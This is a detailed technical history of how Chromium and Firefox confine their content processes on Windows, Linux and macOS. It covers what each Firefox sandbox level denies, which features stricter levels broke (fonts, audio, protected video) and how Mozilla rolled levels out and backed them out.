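# How browsers tightened their sandboxes in stages, what broke, and what this means for coding-agent defaults

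## What a browser sandbox restricts and why restrictions break features

A web browser fetches code and data from strangers and processes them on the user's computer. The parsers for images, fonts, video and scripts contain bugs, and a malicious page can use one to take control of the process that runs the parser. A sandbox is a set of operating-system restrictions on a process that limit what the attacker gains, even if the attacker controls the code running inside. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and Mozilla's Firefox both sandbox the processes that handle web pages.

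The developers of both browsers tightened their sandboxes over years, and sometimes loosened them again, because each permission they removed broke something for someone. Makers of coding agents (programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine) now face a similar choice of default, and there is a long public record of how that choice turned out for the browsers.

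### One privileged process and many confined ones

Operating systems apply most access rules to whole processes, so a browser must run its page-rendering code in a separate process before it can deny that code access to the disk. Firefox began as a single process. According to Mozilla's *Gecko Processes*, its developers first moved plugins such as Flash into separate processes for security and stability, then web content, then graphics on some platforms, and later media codecs, virtual reality and network sockets. Chromium's *Multi-process Architecture* compares the benefits of splitting up a browser this way to those that memory protection and access control brought to operating systems.

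The content process, which Chromium calls the renderer, parses and runs web pages. The GPU process talks to the graphics driver and puts finished frames on the screen. Chromium also has utility processes, each running one service, such as networking, audio or printing. A parent process starts and manages all of these and draws the browser's own interface. Mozilla's *Process Model* lists the parent process as unsandboxed.

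When a confined process (the "target") needs something beyond its own rights, it sends a request to its parent process (the "broker"). The broker checks the request against a policy, then either performs the action and returns the result or refuses. Chromium's content processes get almost everything they use this way. The broker opens the file or other resource and passes the target a handle, which is a reference the target can use to access the open resource.

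According to Chromium's *Sandbox FAQ*, the confined process can freely use only processor time and memory, so an attacker who exploits a bug in it cannot install lasting malware or read the user's files. The attacker can still look for a bug in how the parent process handles requests. Chromium's developers accept that risk because a small message interface is easier to write correctly and review than a whole browser engine. The sandbox also does not protect against bugs in the operating-system kernel.

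### The controls on Windows

Firefox's Windows sandbox has Chromium's code at its core, as Mozilla documents, and the two browsers therefore share a vocabulary.

The central control is the access token, which every Windows process carries. It records the user's identity, groups and privileges, and Windows compares it with an object's permissions whenever the process tries to open a file, a registry key or another process. The sandbox derives a weaker token from the parent's. It marks groups as "deny only", so that membership can still cost the process access but can no longer win it any. It adds a list of restricting identities, and a request must then pass a second check against that list alone. It also removes privileges. The access token level determines how far all this goes. Source comments by Chromium and Mozilla give the strict end of the scale:

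| Access token level | User's groups that can still win access | Identities in the second check | Privileges left |
|---|---|---|---|
| USER_LOCKDOWN | none | the null identity | none |
| USER_RESTRICTED | none | RESTRICTED | passing through directories |
| USER_LIMITED | Users, Everyone, Interactive | Users, Everyone, RESTRICTED | passing through directories |

Chromium's content processes run with the strictest Windows access token. *Sandbox*, Chromium's design document, says it is nearly impossible to find an existing resource that Windows would open for a process with this token. According to a comment in Mozilla's copy of the code, most of the sandbox's protection relies on the token setting.

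Windows also labels processes and objects with an integrity level: untrusted, low, medium, high or system. By default, a process can read an object with a higher label than its own but cannot modify it. Ordinary desktop programs run at medium. In Chromium 75, the parent process ran at medium, the GPU process at low and the content processes at untrusted. Chromium's developers consider the label somewhat redundant when the token is strict. It matters more when the token is looser, because USER_LIMITED still lets a process access objects that are open to everyone.

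Some actions have no permissions that Windows could check against a process's token. A job object, a Windows container for processes, can block several of these actions for the processes inside it: using the clipboard, changing display settings, hooking into other programs' input and starting child processes.

In Windows, a desktop is a kernel object that holds windows, and programs with windows on the same desktop can send each other messages without any security check. A confined process could use these messages to manipulate a more privileged program, so the sandbox also places its target processes on a separate, invisible desktop. Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explains that Windows similarly keeps its login screen on another desktop so that ordinary applications cannot steal the password.

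Process mitigations are switches that stop a single process from using a technique or making a class of calls. One blocks unsigned libraries. Another, Arbitrary Code Guard, prevents the process from creating new executable code, so Chromium cannot apply it to content processes that compile JavaScript while the page runs. A third, Win32k lockdown, blocks the kernel's window and graphics calls.

These restrictions rely on Windows enforcing file permissions. The old FAT32 file system doesn't store permissions, so sandboxed code can read and write files on a USB stick that uses it if the code can guess their paths.

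### Linux and macOS

On Linux, Chromium's sandbox combines two layers. The first uses namespaces and chroot to limit what a process can see and reach. A process in a new process namespace can't see other programs, and one in a new network namespace has no direct route to the network. Chroot changes the directory that the process treats as the root of the file system, and Chromium points it at an empty, read-only one. The second layer, seccomp-bpf, has the kernel run a small filter program on every system call, which is a request from a process to the kernel. The filter allows or blocks each call, and blocking calls also keeps attackers from reaching much of the kernel's code.

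The filter alone would not be enough. Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* warns that one process could tamper with another that runs under a different filter, for example by opening files in /proc, where Linux exposes running processes. Namespaces and chroot prevent that.

macOS has Seatbelt, through which a process confines itself under a written profile of allow and deny rules. Chromium's profiles all contain the rule `(deny default)`, and every permission after that needs its own line. A rule can name a folder, a system service or a single system call. The same denied feature may therefore require a group membership on Windows, a system call on Linux and a named service on macOS, and a sandbox change that works on one platform tells developers little about the others.

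### Dropping rights after start-up

A Windows program cannot easily start with almost no rights, because the Windows loader opens many resources before the program's own code runs. The standard C library opens more, and Microsoft documents few of them. Chromium therefore gives a new Windows process two tokens. The process as a whole has the lockdown token, while its first thread temporarily uses a more privileged initial token. That thread loads what it needs and then calls a function named `LowerToken()`. After that, only the lockdown token remains, and the process cannot undo the change.

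Firefox's settings follow the same pattern under the names "initial" and "delayed". According to Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox*, for example, a content process can start at low integrity and then drop to untrusted. The drop has to happen before the process touches untrusted data. Anything the process opened earlier stays open, so an attacker who takes over the process can use any handle the start-up code forgot to close. The drop can also make a process lose access to itself. *Set process ACL to the delayed integrity level in LowerToken* (Owen, 2024) preserves that access by changing the label on the process's own permissions when the drop happens.

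On macOS, Chromium long relied on a "warm-up", which meant calling troublesome system programming interfaces once before turning the sandbox on. Chromium's *OSX Sandboxing Design* explains that Apple did not document which privileges its interfaces needed. Nobody knew exactly what the warm-up calls had opened, and this changed with each macOS update. *Mac Sandbox V2 Design Doc*, by kerrnel and rsesek, describes the warm-up's replacement, a small helper program that applies the sandbox profile before loading the browser's code.

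They describe the decision as a trade between two risks. Compatibility risk is the chance that Apple changes what a system library needs and the sandbox blocks it. Security risk is the chance that an attacker exploits something the sandbox allows. Removing the warm-up raised the compatibility risk and lowered the security risk. They write that the new design "eliminates security risk", but this is true at most of the warm-up itself, because attackers can still target the resources that a profile permits.

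### Why a denied call becomes a broken feature

Much of the code in a browser dates from when every process had its user's full rights, so it opens files and contacts system services directly. When a sandbox blocks these calls, they return errors that the programmers didn't expect, and the program crashes or continues without the file or service.

Browser developers can rewrite their own code to work in a sandbox, but third-party code is harder to sandbox. Chromium's FAQ advises sandboxing only code that one fully controls or fully understands. A third-party component may need to create a temporary file or show a warning dialog, and an update on the user's machine may later change its behaviour. According to Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox*, a seccomp-bpf filter needs a complete list of the system calls a process might make, including those from libraries that the browser's developers did not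 write. Tests find only the calls they trigger. Chromium's *The Mac Sandbox* cautions that unit tests on macOS do not run inside the sandbox at all.

Drivers and related software can need system features that a sandbox blocks. Firefox's strictest Linux level blocks an old form of shared memory, but Mozilla lifts the block on machines that use fglrx, a graphics driver for AMD cards, or VirtualGL, a tool for remote 3D graphics. The libraries that come with virtual-reality headsets need system features that Mozilla wants to deny to other processes, so Firefox runs these libraries in a separate, less restricted process.

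Screen readers and other accessibility tools must exchange information with the programs they describe. In Mozilla's macOS bug report *Sandbox breaks font rendering for users with fonts managed via Linotype FontExplorerX*, an engineer told a user to expect log lines showing that the sandbox had blocked registration with "com.apple.axserver". The name suggests the accessibility service, but the report does not connect the blocked registration to any fault.

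Injected libraries are a further problem on Windows, where antivirus products and other software insert them into running programs. Inside a sandbox, these libraries malfunction at best and let an attacker escape at worst.

Under Chromium's macOS guidance, developers can handle a denied request by allowing the access in the policy if the process needs it, having the parent process perform it in a controlled way, or changing the code if it didn't need the access. An exception is a permission for one named path, system call or service inside an otherwise strict sandbox. On Windows, for example, a rule can allow read-only access to files in one folder whose names match a pattern.

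Chromium's Windows sandbox can intercept calls from code that nobody can change. It patches certain Windows functions inside the confined process so that a request, such as one to open a file, goes to the parent process, which checks it against the policy and returns the result. Chromium's developers stress that this forwarding is for compatibility, not security. The patch sits in memory that an attacker may already control, and hostile code can bypass it by calling the kernel directly. The kernel then checks the process's weak token and denies the request. A faulty interception therefore breaks a feature without weakening the sandbox. A careless policy exception is more dangerous because it expands what the parent will do for any code in the confined process.

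### From a refused read to a page of question marks

A Firefox bug on macOS shows how a sandbox restriction can break a feature. A user of Nightly, Firefox's earliest test version, reported that question-mark symbols had replaced the text on some web pages. The fonts involved came from Adobe Creative Cloud, whose desktop program copies fonts to the user's machine. Mozilla's *Broken Fonts on macOS due to content process sandbox denying access* records the search for the cause.

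Jonathan Kew, the engineer investigating the problem, eventually found that Nightly ran the content process at sandbox level 2 while other versions ran it at level 1. Setting the level back to 1 restored the text. The system log then showed the refused call, `deny file-read-data`, with the path of a font file inside the user's Library folder. Level 2 blocked access to most of that folder, where Adobe kept its fonts.

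Firefox's unsandboxed parent process could access the Adobe fonts and passed their names to the content process as available. When the content process used Core Graphics, Apple's drawing library, to draw text in one of these fonts, the sandbox blocked Core Graphics from reading the font file, and Firefox displayed missing-character symbols instead of letters.

Kew reproduced the failure in Nightly code from August 2016, which ruled out the first suspected cause, a change to Firefox's font code that December. He concluded that before the December change, Firefox had silently substituted a default font such as Helvetica, which looked similar enough that nobody complained. The sandbox had broken a feature for months without producing a bug report, so a lack of bug reports from a test channel is weak evidence that a restriction does no harm.

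The parent process could not read the font file instead, because Apple's library opened it rather than Firefox's own code. The parent process also could not list the right folders in advance, since a user might activate fonts while the browser was running. Mozilla added an exception for Adobe's folder in Firefox 55, although a reviewer worried about hard-coding one company's path into the sandbox.

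His worry proved justified. FontExplorer X, another font manager, could store fonts anywhere on the disk, so Mozilla next let content processes read any file with a font extension. Users of a third program, Font Agent Pro, still saw boxed letters, according to Mozilla's *Fonts don't display correctly with content sandboxing on macOS*. Mozilla's *Remote access to fonts from custom directories, font managers* describes the extension rule as a low-risk stopgap, which Mozilla replaced in Firefox 60. The replacement depended on permissions that OS X 10.11 and earlier did not issue automatically. Text broke again on those versions, and Mozilla restored the old rules, according to its *Fonts not displaying with FontExplorer X fonts in Firefox 60*.

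### Release channels and backouts

The Adobe fault reached only Nightly users because Mozilla sends changes to one audience at a time through separate release channels. Under the current schedule in Mozilla's *Pocket Guide*, new Nightly builds appear every 12 hours, and every two weeks the accumulated code moves to Beta, where it stabilises for another two weeks. The finished version goes to 25 percent of Release users on a Tuesday and to everyone on the Thursday.

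If a change causes failures, developers can back it out (remove it from the source tree) or leave the code in place and switch the feature off through a preference, a stored setting that may differ between channels. Mozilla prefers switching a feature off to rushing a fix into Beta or Release. Firefox's sandbox level is such a preference, so Kew could test his suspicion by changing one number. Mozilla describes the levels as mainly a tool for debugging a rollout.

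## What each Firefox content-sandbox level denies

Firefox reads the sandbox level for its content processes from the preference `security.sandbox.content.level`. Each level is a set of restrictions, and higher levels are stricter.

The numbered levels replaced an on/off switch. Firefox's plugin sandbox was about to get a second switch, `moreStrictSandbox`, when a reviewer at Mozilla warned that "once you have two states, you will probably need a third". He suggested integers instead, with 0 for no sandbox and a new number for each layer the developers added. Bob Owen, who made most of the Windows changes below, did the same for content processes in Firefox 39. According to Mozilla's *Change the Content (e10s) moreStrict sandbox pref to an integer*, he also gave every platform the same preference, because he had decided that his earlier platform-specific one was a mistake. The platforms share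 only the preference's name, and each has its own scale of levels.

### Windows

| Level | What it denies or changes | Firefox version |
|---|---|---|
| 0, before Firefox 49 | USER_NON_ADMIN token; medium integrity; no job restrictions | 37 |
| 1 | Low integrity: no writing outside low-integrity folders | 40, on Nightly |
| 2 | A stricter policy than low integrity alone | Nightly's level in 2017 |
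| 3 | USER_LIMITED token and a restricted job | Code added in 55 |
| 6 | By this level: a lockdown job, a separate desktop and window station, and locked-down default permissions | 76 |
| 7 | Untrusted integrity after start-up | 126 on Nightly, 128 on Release |
| 8 | USER_RESTRICTED token: no reading of nearly anything that has an access control list | Nightly in 2024; one user's default around 136 |

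In 2014, Mozilla began launching Windows content processes through the sandbox code, but with a token that left their access unchanged. In Firefox 37, Owen replaced this token with USER_NON_ADMIN, which withholds administrator rights. In Mozilla's *Use the USER_NON_ADMIN access token by default for the Windows content sandbox*, he described this as the only restriction the developers believed they could add without breaking things. The process still ran at medium integrity. Owen later wrote in Mozilla's *Make a 0 security.sandbox.content.level turn off the content process sandbox* that these settings would not provide a credible sandbox "of any sort".

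Low integrity, introduced in Firefox 40, was the first restriction with real force. The main obstacle had been audio, which a separate change was about to fix. Mozilla's *Change content sandbox level 1 to a working low integrity sandbox* lists two other preparations: a rule letting content processes reach the crash reporter, and a low-integrity temporary folder created early in Firefox's start-up. A content process could then write only to that folder and other places labelled low-integrity. It could still read every file the user could, so the restriction protected the user's documents from changes but not from theft.

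Owen first planned to add low integrity to level 0, then the default, according to Mozilla's *Change the default Windows content sandbox to low integrity*. By the time he turned it on for Nightly, he intended to tell developers how to go back to level 0 if they suspected the sandbox was causing a fault, so the new policy must have become level 1. In Firefox 49 he changed level 0 from a weak sandbox to no sandbox, because Mozilla wanted to run experiments on Beta users with the sandbox on and off.

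Progress after that was slow. In 2017, gHacks' *How to change Firefox's Sandbox security level* still listed level 2 for Nightly on Windows and level 1 for the other channels. Level 3 entered the Firefox 55 code after being backed out twice. Mozilla's *Implement Windows Level 3 content process sandbox* defines it as level 2 with a USER_LIMITED token and the JOB_RESTRICTED job setting.

The USER_LIMITED token was the first to restrict reading substantially. A process with this token fails the second check on any file that only the user's own account may open. Firefox kept such files in the user's profile, the folder that holds bookmarks, passwords and settings. The developers therefore had to add rules that let content processes read two of the profile's subfolders, `chrome` and `extensions`, and write to their own temporary folder.

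Later in 2017, Mozilla raised the job setting from JOB_RESTRICTED to JOB_LOCKDOWN. By level 6, the default since Firefox 76, content processes also had a separate desktop and a separate window station, the Windows object that groups desktops with a clipboard. Firefox had also locked down the default Windows permissions on objects they created. According to Tor Project's *Audit the Content Process Sandbox Level bump in ESR68.8 on Windows*, Mozilla moved to level 6 to fix the vulnerabilities CVE-2020-12388 and CVE-2020-12389, and backported the change to the long-term support version 68.8, on which the Tor Browser was based.

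The two most recent levels, 7 and 8, each changed one setting. Mozilla lists the same job setting and process mitigations for levels 6, 7 and 8, including a block on loading libraries from network locations.

Level 7 lowers the integrity label applied after start-up from low to untrusted. The change reached Nightly in Firefox 126, according to Mozilla's *Use untrusted integrity as the delayed integrity for the content process sandbox*, and Release in Firefox 128. The user who filed Mozilla's *Ship untrusted integrity on content process and extension process for Windows* had asked Mozilla to follow Chrome in making this change. Owen described the benefit in a suggested release note as a further limit on writing. Some tests of WebCodecs, a web interface for encoding and decoding media, also began to pass because the restriction caused Firefox to fall back to another method.

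Level 8 replaces the USER_LIMITED token with USER_RESTRICTED, which leaves only the identity RESTRICTED in the second check. The content process can therefore no longer open a file that every user of the machine may read. Owen (2024) announced in *Windows content process sandbox strengthening* that this removes read access to nearly all resources with an access control list. Mozilla enabled the change in Nightly in June 2024, backed it out because of problems with encrypted video and performance, and enabled it again in August. Even at this level, Firefox's token is one step looser than the USER_LOCKDOWN token of Chromium's content processes.

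### Linux

On Linux, each level includes the restrictions of the levels below it.

| Level | What it adds to the denials | Firefox version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many system calls, including process creation; System V IPC unless a driver or tool needs it | 50, on Nightly |
| 2 | Writing files, except shared memory, the temporary folder and video hardware | 54 on Release |
| 3 | Reading files, except themes, fonts, shared data and libraries | In development while 54 was on Release |
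| 4 | Network connections and local sockets; adds chroot and, where available, user namespaces | 60 |
| 5 | Connections to the X display server | Numbered in 140, but older |
| 6 | Device commands (`ioctl`) outside an allowed set | Probably 140 |

Level 1 is the seccomp-bpf filter on system calls. It reached Nightly in Firefox 50, about four years after a user filed *Enable seccomp-bpf for nightly desktop Firefox content processes on Linux* with Mozilla. The filter stopped a content process from starting other programs but let it open files directly, so an attacker could plant a command in a script that runs at the user's next login. Mozilla calls the level "trivially escapable" in a comment in its current source code.

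Level 2 closed this gap for writes by sending them through a broker in the parent process, and level 3 did the same for reads. An older Mozilla status table shows level 2 on Release with Firefox 54, when the development branch had already moved to level 3. Level 3 still allows reads of the user's theme, the fonts, and the libraries that draw both, because a page needs them on a Linux desktop. Pages that the user opens from the local disk cannot work without reading local files, so Firefox renders them in a separate kind of content process, which may read all files according to Mozilla's *Sandbox.h*.

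The file rules also affected add-ons on every platform. Old-style add-ons could run scripts inside content processes, and some of these scripts opened files directly. Mozilla told the developers to change this code before the restrictions reached users. Scripts in newer WebExtension add-ons were unaffected.

Level 4 denies network access. A content process rarely needs a direct connection for web pages, because the parent process can fetch them, but it did need sockets for sound. PulseAudio, a common Linux audio server, receives sound through a socket. Its client library also contacted the X server, the program that draws windows on many Linux desktops, to look up its configuration. In Mozilla's bug report *Remove socket creation/connect from Desktop Linux content processes*, the engineer Jed Davis called the X server connection "very problematic for security in any case". He considered letting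 the broker open local sockets for the content process, but Mozilla instead moved audio out of that process. Level 4 became the default in Firefox 60, about three years after Davis opened the report.

Mozilla's wiki wrongly attributes the blocking of System V IPC, an old set of calls for shared memory and messages between processes, to level 4. When a colleague made a similar change to the comments in the source code, Davis corrected him in Mozilla's *firefox.js comments are outdated*, explaining that Firefox restricts these calls from level 1 onwards unless it detects software that needs them. He added that ALSA uses these calls but PulseAudio, the other common Linux sound system, does not. The table above follows Davis's account because he wrote much of this sandbox.

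Level 5 first appeared in Firefox 140, but the restriction is older. Firefox previously controlled it through a separate preference, `security.sandbox.content.headless`, which ran content processes without a display and blocked connections to the X server. According to an early source comment, preserved in Mozilla's *Backed out 4 changesets (bug 1644917, bug 1640345) for causing failures*, the preference was experimental and broke Flash and WebGL, the web's interface for 3D graphics. By 2025 it was the normal configuration, and Mozilla no longer supported turning it off. Mozilla's *Convert `security.sandbox.content.headless` into Linux content sandbox level 5* then made the restriction part of the level scale. This raised the level number for users with default settings, but their content processes lost no further access.

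Davis proposed the conversion to make room for a level 6, which restricts `ioctl`. Programs use this system call to send device-specific commands to drivers, and one of them, TIOCSTI, simulates typing in a terminal. A compromised process could use it to enter shell commands as if the user had typed them.

Mozilla had wanted to restrict ioctl since 2016, but graphics drivers ran inside the content process and depended on it. Mozilla's *Investigate possibility to restrict sys_ioctl arguments* shows how hard it was to list the permitted commands. Davis first found one family of commands for Linux's standard graphics interface and another for Nvidia's driver. He then saw the Nvidia driver use a third family at startup, and two more when a program used Nvidia's card for general computing. He settled for blocking the terminal-related commands, which Firefox did from version 58, according to Mozilla's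 *Block tty ioctls like TIOCSTI in Linux content processes*. The broader restriction had to wait until content processes no longer used the graphics driver, which is why level 6 builds on level 5.

### macOS

The macOS scale has three levels, which differ mainly in the files a content process can read.

| Level | What it adds to the denials | Firefox version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writing to most of the disk; network connections; starting programs and processes; printing | 52 on Release |
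| 2 | Reading the user's `Library` folder and most of the Firefox profile | Nightly only |
| 3 | All remaining writes; reading the home folder and most of the disk; cameras; most system services | 56 on Release |

Level 2 never shipped to ordinary users because it stopped them from opening some web pages saved on their own disk, and the separate process for local files was not yet ready. In Mozilla's *Hard code the lowest allowable content process sandbox at level 1*, the engineer Haik Aftandilian explained that the team would skip to level 3 rather than redefine level 2, to avoid confusing colleagues. He expected level 3 in Firefox 55, but Mozilla's status table lists Firefox 56.

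At level 3, according to Mozilla, a content process can still use the microphone and the window server, the macOS service that manages what appears on the screen. It can also read the metadata of files throughout the disk, even where it cannot read their contents. The developers described removing access to the microphone and the window server as work in progress and did not assign it a new level.

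### What the numbers can and cannot tell a user

The preference has the same name on every platform, but its levels are not comparable across platforms, so the gap between level 8 on Windows and level 3 on macOS does not measure a difference in safety. Content processes lost network access at level 1 on macOS but only at level 4 on Linux. At level 3, the user's private files became largely unreadable on Windows, macOS and Linux, but access to other files still differed. On Windows, files open to every user stayed readable until level 8, while the Linux broker already blocked access to most of the disk at level 3.

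Comparing levels between versions on the same platform is also unreliable, because Mozilla changes what a level blocks without changing its number. Firefox 58 blocked terminal commands on Linux without adding a new level. On macOS, Mozilla added and later removed the font exceptions without changing the level. Some restrictions aren't tied to the levels. Win32k lockdown on Windows, for example, has its own preference and can be off at any level.

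On Linux, users can also set three more preferences that let content processes read extra folders, write to extra folders, and make extra system calls. Two machines at Linux level 4 can therefore have different sandboxes. Mozilla provides these preferences for unusual distributions and recommends them over lowering the level, since an exception for one folder leaves the rest of the sandbox in place.

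The levels serve mainly to debug a rollout, so for most process types Mozilla maintains only the current level and the one released before it. It does not guarantee that any other value changes the sandbox's behaviour. Mozilla keeps the earlier level so that users can check whether a fault disappears when they go back to it. Owen's notice about level 8 asked anyone who suspected the new token of causing a fault to set the level to 7, restart the browser and test again.

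Older levels decay because nobody tests them. While Nightly was already on a later Linux level, one developer set the preference back to 1 to check how Firefox had behaved before. His content processes crashed at start-up because the filter killed them for making a disallowed system call. Mozilla's *content-process startup crash* records a fix in Firefox 52. Mozilla later removed level 1 because it needed extra filter code that was untested and "tended to bit-rot", according to the comment explaining the removal.

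The level set in the preference may also differ from the level Firefox enforces. In Firefox 148, Mozilla's *SandboxSettings.cpp* raises any value below 6 to 6 on Windows, and any value below 1 to 1 on macOS outside Nightly. On Linux, a user can still turn the sandbox off by setting the level to 0, but Firefox treats 1 as 2.

Mozilla's code also lowers the level when another setting would make the strict sandbox fail:

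- On Windows, level 8 becomes 7 if the user has moved work such as WebGL or media decoding back into the content process.
- On Linux, levels above 3 become 3 if the content process has to reach the sound system directly.
- Level 6 on Linux becomes 5 in safe mode, Firefox's troubleshooting mode, until the `ioctl` restriction has had more testing.

Firefox's `about:support` page shows both the configured and the effective sandbox level. The effective level is more useful for finding out how a browser is running.

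### The defaults today

Firefox now appears to run content processes at level 8 on Windows, level 3 on macOS and level 6 on Linux. The evidence is strongest for macOS and weakest for Linux.

On macOS, the default level has been 3 since Firefox 56. Mozilla's current policy file still defines levels 1, 2 and 3, although the developers announced plans to remove the lower two.

Mozilla's wiki page lists conflicting default levels for Windows. Its status table has level 6 on every channel, while its feature table has level 7 on Release and level 8 on Nightly. The status table is out of date, because level 7 shipped to Release in Firefox 128. The feature table also seems out of date. In *Sandbox how many levels are there*, a thread on Mozilla's support forum, a user who had never changed the preference found it set to 8 around the time of Firefox 136.0.4. A second user, TyDraniu, confirmed 8 as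 the Windows value and gave 3 for macOS and 4 for Linux. A forum reply is weaker evidence than release notes, but this one matches Owen's announcements and the fallback from 8 to 7 in the source.

TyDraniu's figure of 4 for Linux was right when he wrote it, since level 5 did not exist until Firefox 140. Two pieces of evidence in Mozilla's records suggest that level 6 followed at once or soon after. First, the safe-mode rule would have little purpose if Firefox did not normally run above level 5. Second, Mozilla later traced a problem with WebRTC, the web's interface for live audio and video calls, to the `ioctl` restriction and asked to fix it in the long-term support version 140. That version must therefore have included the restriction, at least for the separate process that handles network sockets.

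In the 2026 thread *Firefox in Flatbak shows sandbox level 6*, LinuxFan58 reported seeing the value 6 on a Linux laptop and asked whether Flatpak, a packaging system with its own sandbox, had caused it. Others in the thread thought it had, partly because a chatbot said so. A new Firefox default is a simpler explanation, though LinuxFan58 had been changing security settings at the time and may have raised the level by hand.

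The same thread mentions a level 9 for Windows. The fallback code only checks whether the value is at least 8, so it doesn't show whether level 9 exists. According to Mozilla's wiki, values above the current default are not implemented, so a user gains nothing by guessing at a higher one.

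## How Mozilla releases, withdraws and locks in a stricter level

Once the code for a stricter sandbox level exists, Mozilla turns it on with a patch that raises one number in Firefox's default settings. Most of the work is finding out what the stricter level breaks.

The developer first sends the patch to Mozilla's "try" servers, which build Firefox with it and run the automated tests. If the results are good enough and a reviewer agrees, the new level becomes the default on Nightly. A condition in the build keeps the other channels at the old level. According to Mozilla, when Owen released level 7 to all users, he left this condition in the code because he would soon need it for level 8.

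The developer then tells testers what changed. Owen's notice about level 8 asked them to retest at level 7 and attach their reports to one tracking bug. If a fault persists at level 7, the new token did not cause it, so retesting filters out unrelated complaints before they reach the sandbox developers.

Firefox has recorded the state of the sandbox in crash reports since version 50, so the information is there even when a tester doesn't suspect the sandbox. Mozilla's *Record sandboxing status in crash reports* shows that the developers first wanted only a yes or no, but ended up including the sandbox level, whether the machine supports a sandbox, and whether the content process had turned its sandbox on. If that last field is missing, the process crashed before it received the parent process's command to start the sandbox. Mozilla's current list of crash-report fields still includes all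 three.

If Nightly users report no serious faults, the stricter level moves to Beta and Release with the rest of the code. Mozilla's developers call this "riding the trains". For low integrity on Windows, Mozilla's *Let the Windows low integrity content sandbox ride the trains* lists just two steps, building the sandbox on every channel and setting the preference.

Developers can withdraw a level at any point in the rollout. Linux level 3, which blocks most file reads, got as far as Beta in Firefox 56, where it caused faults in old-style add-ons, WebGL, audio and video. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who managed the sandbox team, did not want to move a large number of fixes into Beta, so he returned Beta and Release to level 2 and left level 3 on Nightly. When he requested approval in Mozilla's *Disable sandbox read restrictions (level 3) in Firefox 56*, he wrote that not making the change would be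 risky, because level 2 had already shipped "without much fallout". His reviewer approved the patch.

Mozilla usually tries a withdrawn level again. Owen returned Windows level 4 to Beta in Firefox 58, after reducing an earlier problem to "a more manageable level". He expected conflicts with antivirus products, so he blocked two third-party libraries from loading in sandboxed processes. According to Mozilla's *Let level 4 for the Windows content sandbox ride again*, he planned to drop the separate desktop but keep the other restrictions if the conflicts continued. Level 7 reached Nightly in Firefox 126 with changes that Mozilla had reverted once before. Mozilla has had similar setbacks with the GPU process. For example, it reverted a stricter token on Nightly because of font-loading crashes.

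One kind of machine can also stay at a lower sandbox level than the others, as Windows computers with ARM64 processors did until Firefox 67. Mozilla's *Move ARM64 windows content sandbox back to level 5* explains that before raising the level, the developers had to stop Firefox from loading libraries on several threads at once.

### Level 3 on Windows and the 248-byte leak

Windows level 3 introduced the USER_LIMITED token and the restricted job. Owen began testing it as the Nightly default in 2017. His tests revealed two problems, which he worked through in Mozilla's *Enable Windows level 3 content process sandbox by default on Nightly*.

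The first problem affected debug builds, which contain extra internal checks. One check kept failing because the content process could not find a window it was looking for. A job restriction prevented it from using windows that belong to processes outside the job. Owen lifted this restriction in debug builds only, but he was slightly worried that ordinary builds might need the same change and that the tests were not showing it.

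The second was a memory leak. At the end of the accessibility tests on 64-bit Windows 10, the parent process still held objects it should have freed. This puzzled Owen, because he thought these tests ran without separate content processes. He could not reproduce the leak on his own machine because the tests failed there in so many other ways.

He tested the new token and the new job setting in separate runs on the try servers to narrow down the cause of the leak. In a third run, he used a looser token with only the user's own identity removed for the second access check. That run showed what triggered the leak, but he did not yet know why the memory stayed in use.

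The leak was 248 bytes. Owen proposed raising the leak limit for the accessibility tests on Windows by that amount and filed a separate bug to fix the leak. The reviewer accepted this because it affected one of the smaller test suites on one operating system. Level 3 then landed, but a colleague backed it out because of memory leaks. Owen wrote afterwards that the problem "was more serious than I thought". He dropped the increase, fixed the leak and landed the level again in Firefox 56.

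The number was misleading because it measured only what one set of tests happened to leave behind. Neither Owen nor his reviewer knew what the same fault would do elsewhere. The backout was a small setback, since Owen could land the same patches again once he had the fix.

Level 3 also left a gap in the testing. Debug builds let content processes use the whole temporary folder so that they can write logs, and the tests create their Firefox profiles in that folder. A test that checks which files the sandbox blocks would therefore fail, so Owen turned it off for debug builds on Windows. Because of this folder access and the lifted job restriction, the builds with the most internal checks ran a looser sandbox than the one users received.

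### Level 8 and protected video

Level 8 brought the USER_RESTRICTED token, which blocks nearly all direct reading. Owen spent part of 2024 preparing for it.

The font cache of DirectWrite, a Windows text-drawing library, was one obstacle. The cache opens Firefox's process while acting under that process's own token, and Windows runs two access checks for every restricted token. The request passed the second check but failed the first, because the sandbox had marked the user's own identity as "deny only". Owen (2024) removed that mark in *Don't add user's SID as deny only for restricted tokens*, arguing that this should not weaken the sandbox because a request must pass both checks and the user's identity is not on the list for the second.

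The new token also broke video encoding with Windows Media Foundation, the system's media library, by blocking the library loading and registry reads that encoding requires. Mozilla's *WMF software encoding fails with USER_RESTRICTED acess token level* describes a stopgap for Firefox 129, in which Owen added exceptions that Mozilla could delete once encoding moved to a utility process.

He announced level 8 for the next Nightly on 14 June 2024. Widevine, which decrypts protected video, then failed on Netflix, Amazon Prime, Disney and other services. Firefox was still calling Windows Media Foundation from the content process to check whether the machine could decode a format. Mozilla's *CDM initialisation still fails with USER_RESTRICTED access token level on content process* records that Firefox 130 fixed this by replacing the direct calls with a query to Firefox's own decoder code. The word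 "still" in the title suggests that an earlier fix had missed some of the calls.

Mozilla withdrew level 8 while Owen and his colleagues worked on this fault and on performance problems that he did not describe in his notices. On 22 August, ten weeks after the first notice, Owen announced that level 8 would return in the next Nightly and gave testers the same instructions as before.

In December, Firefox also crashed under the new token on machines where a third-party library, ks3rdhmpg.dll, had loaded into the parent process. The library apparently needed access to a Windows directory of shared system libraries, which the token blocked. When Firefox finds this library in the parent process, it now keeps the new token but lets membership in the group Everyone count in the first access check. Owen (2024), in *When ks3rdhmpg.dll is loaded in the parent, allow Everyone SID for USER_RESTRICTED*,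 acknowledged that this also opens other resources that allow both Everyone and RESTRICTED, but judged it still better than returning these machines to the USER_LIMITED token.

*Sandbox how many levels are there* suggests that level 8 had reached Release by around Firefox 136.0.4, well over six months after the first notice.

### The effective level

The USER_RESTRICTED token denies access needed by some work that Mozilla has moved out of the content process. If a user's other preferences move that work back, Firefox enforces level 7 instead of 8. Mozilla calls the enforced level the effective level.

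The current code at Mozilla lowers level 8 to 7 if any of three conditions holds:

- Some media decoders run in the content process.
- The user has turned off the separate network process.
- WebRTC sends and receives its network traffic outside that process.

An earlier version of Mozilla's code had a fourth condition, for users who ran WebGL in the content process. The same setting could also disable Win32k lockdown. Mozilla has since removed both rules, probably because Firefox no longer lets users run WebGL in that process.

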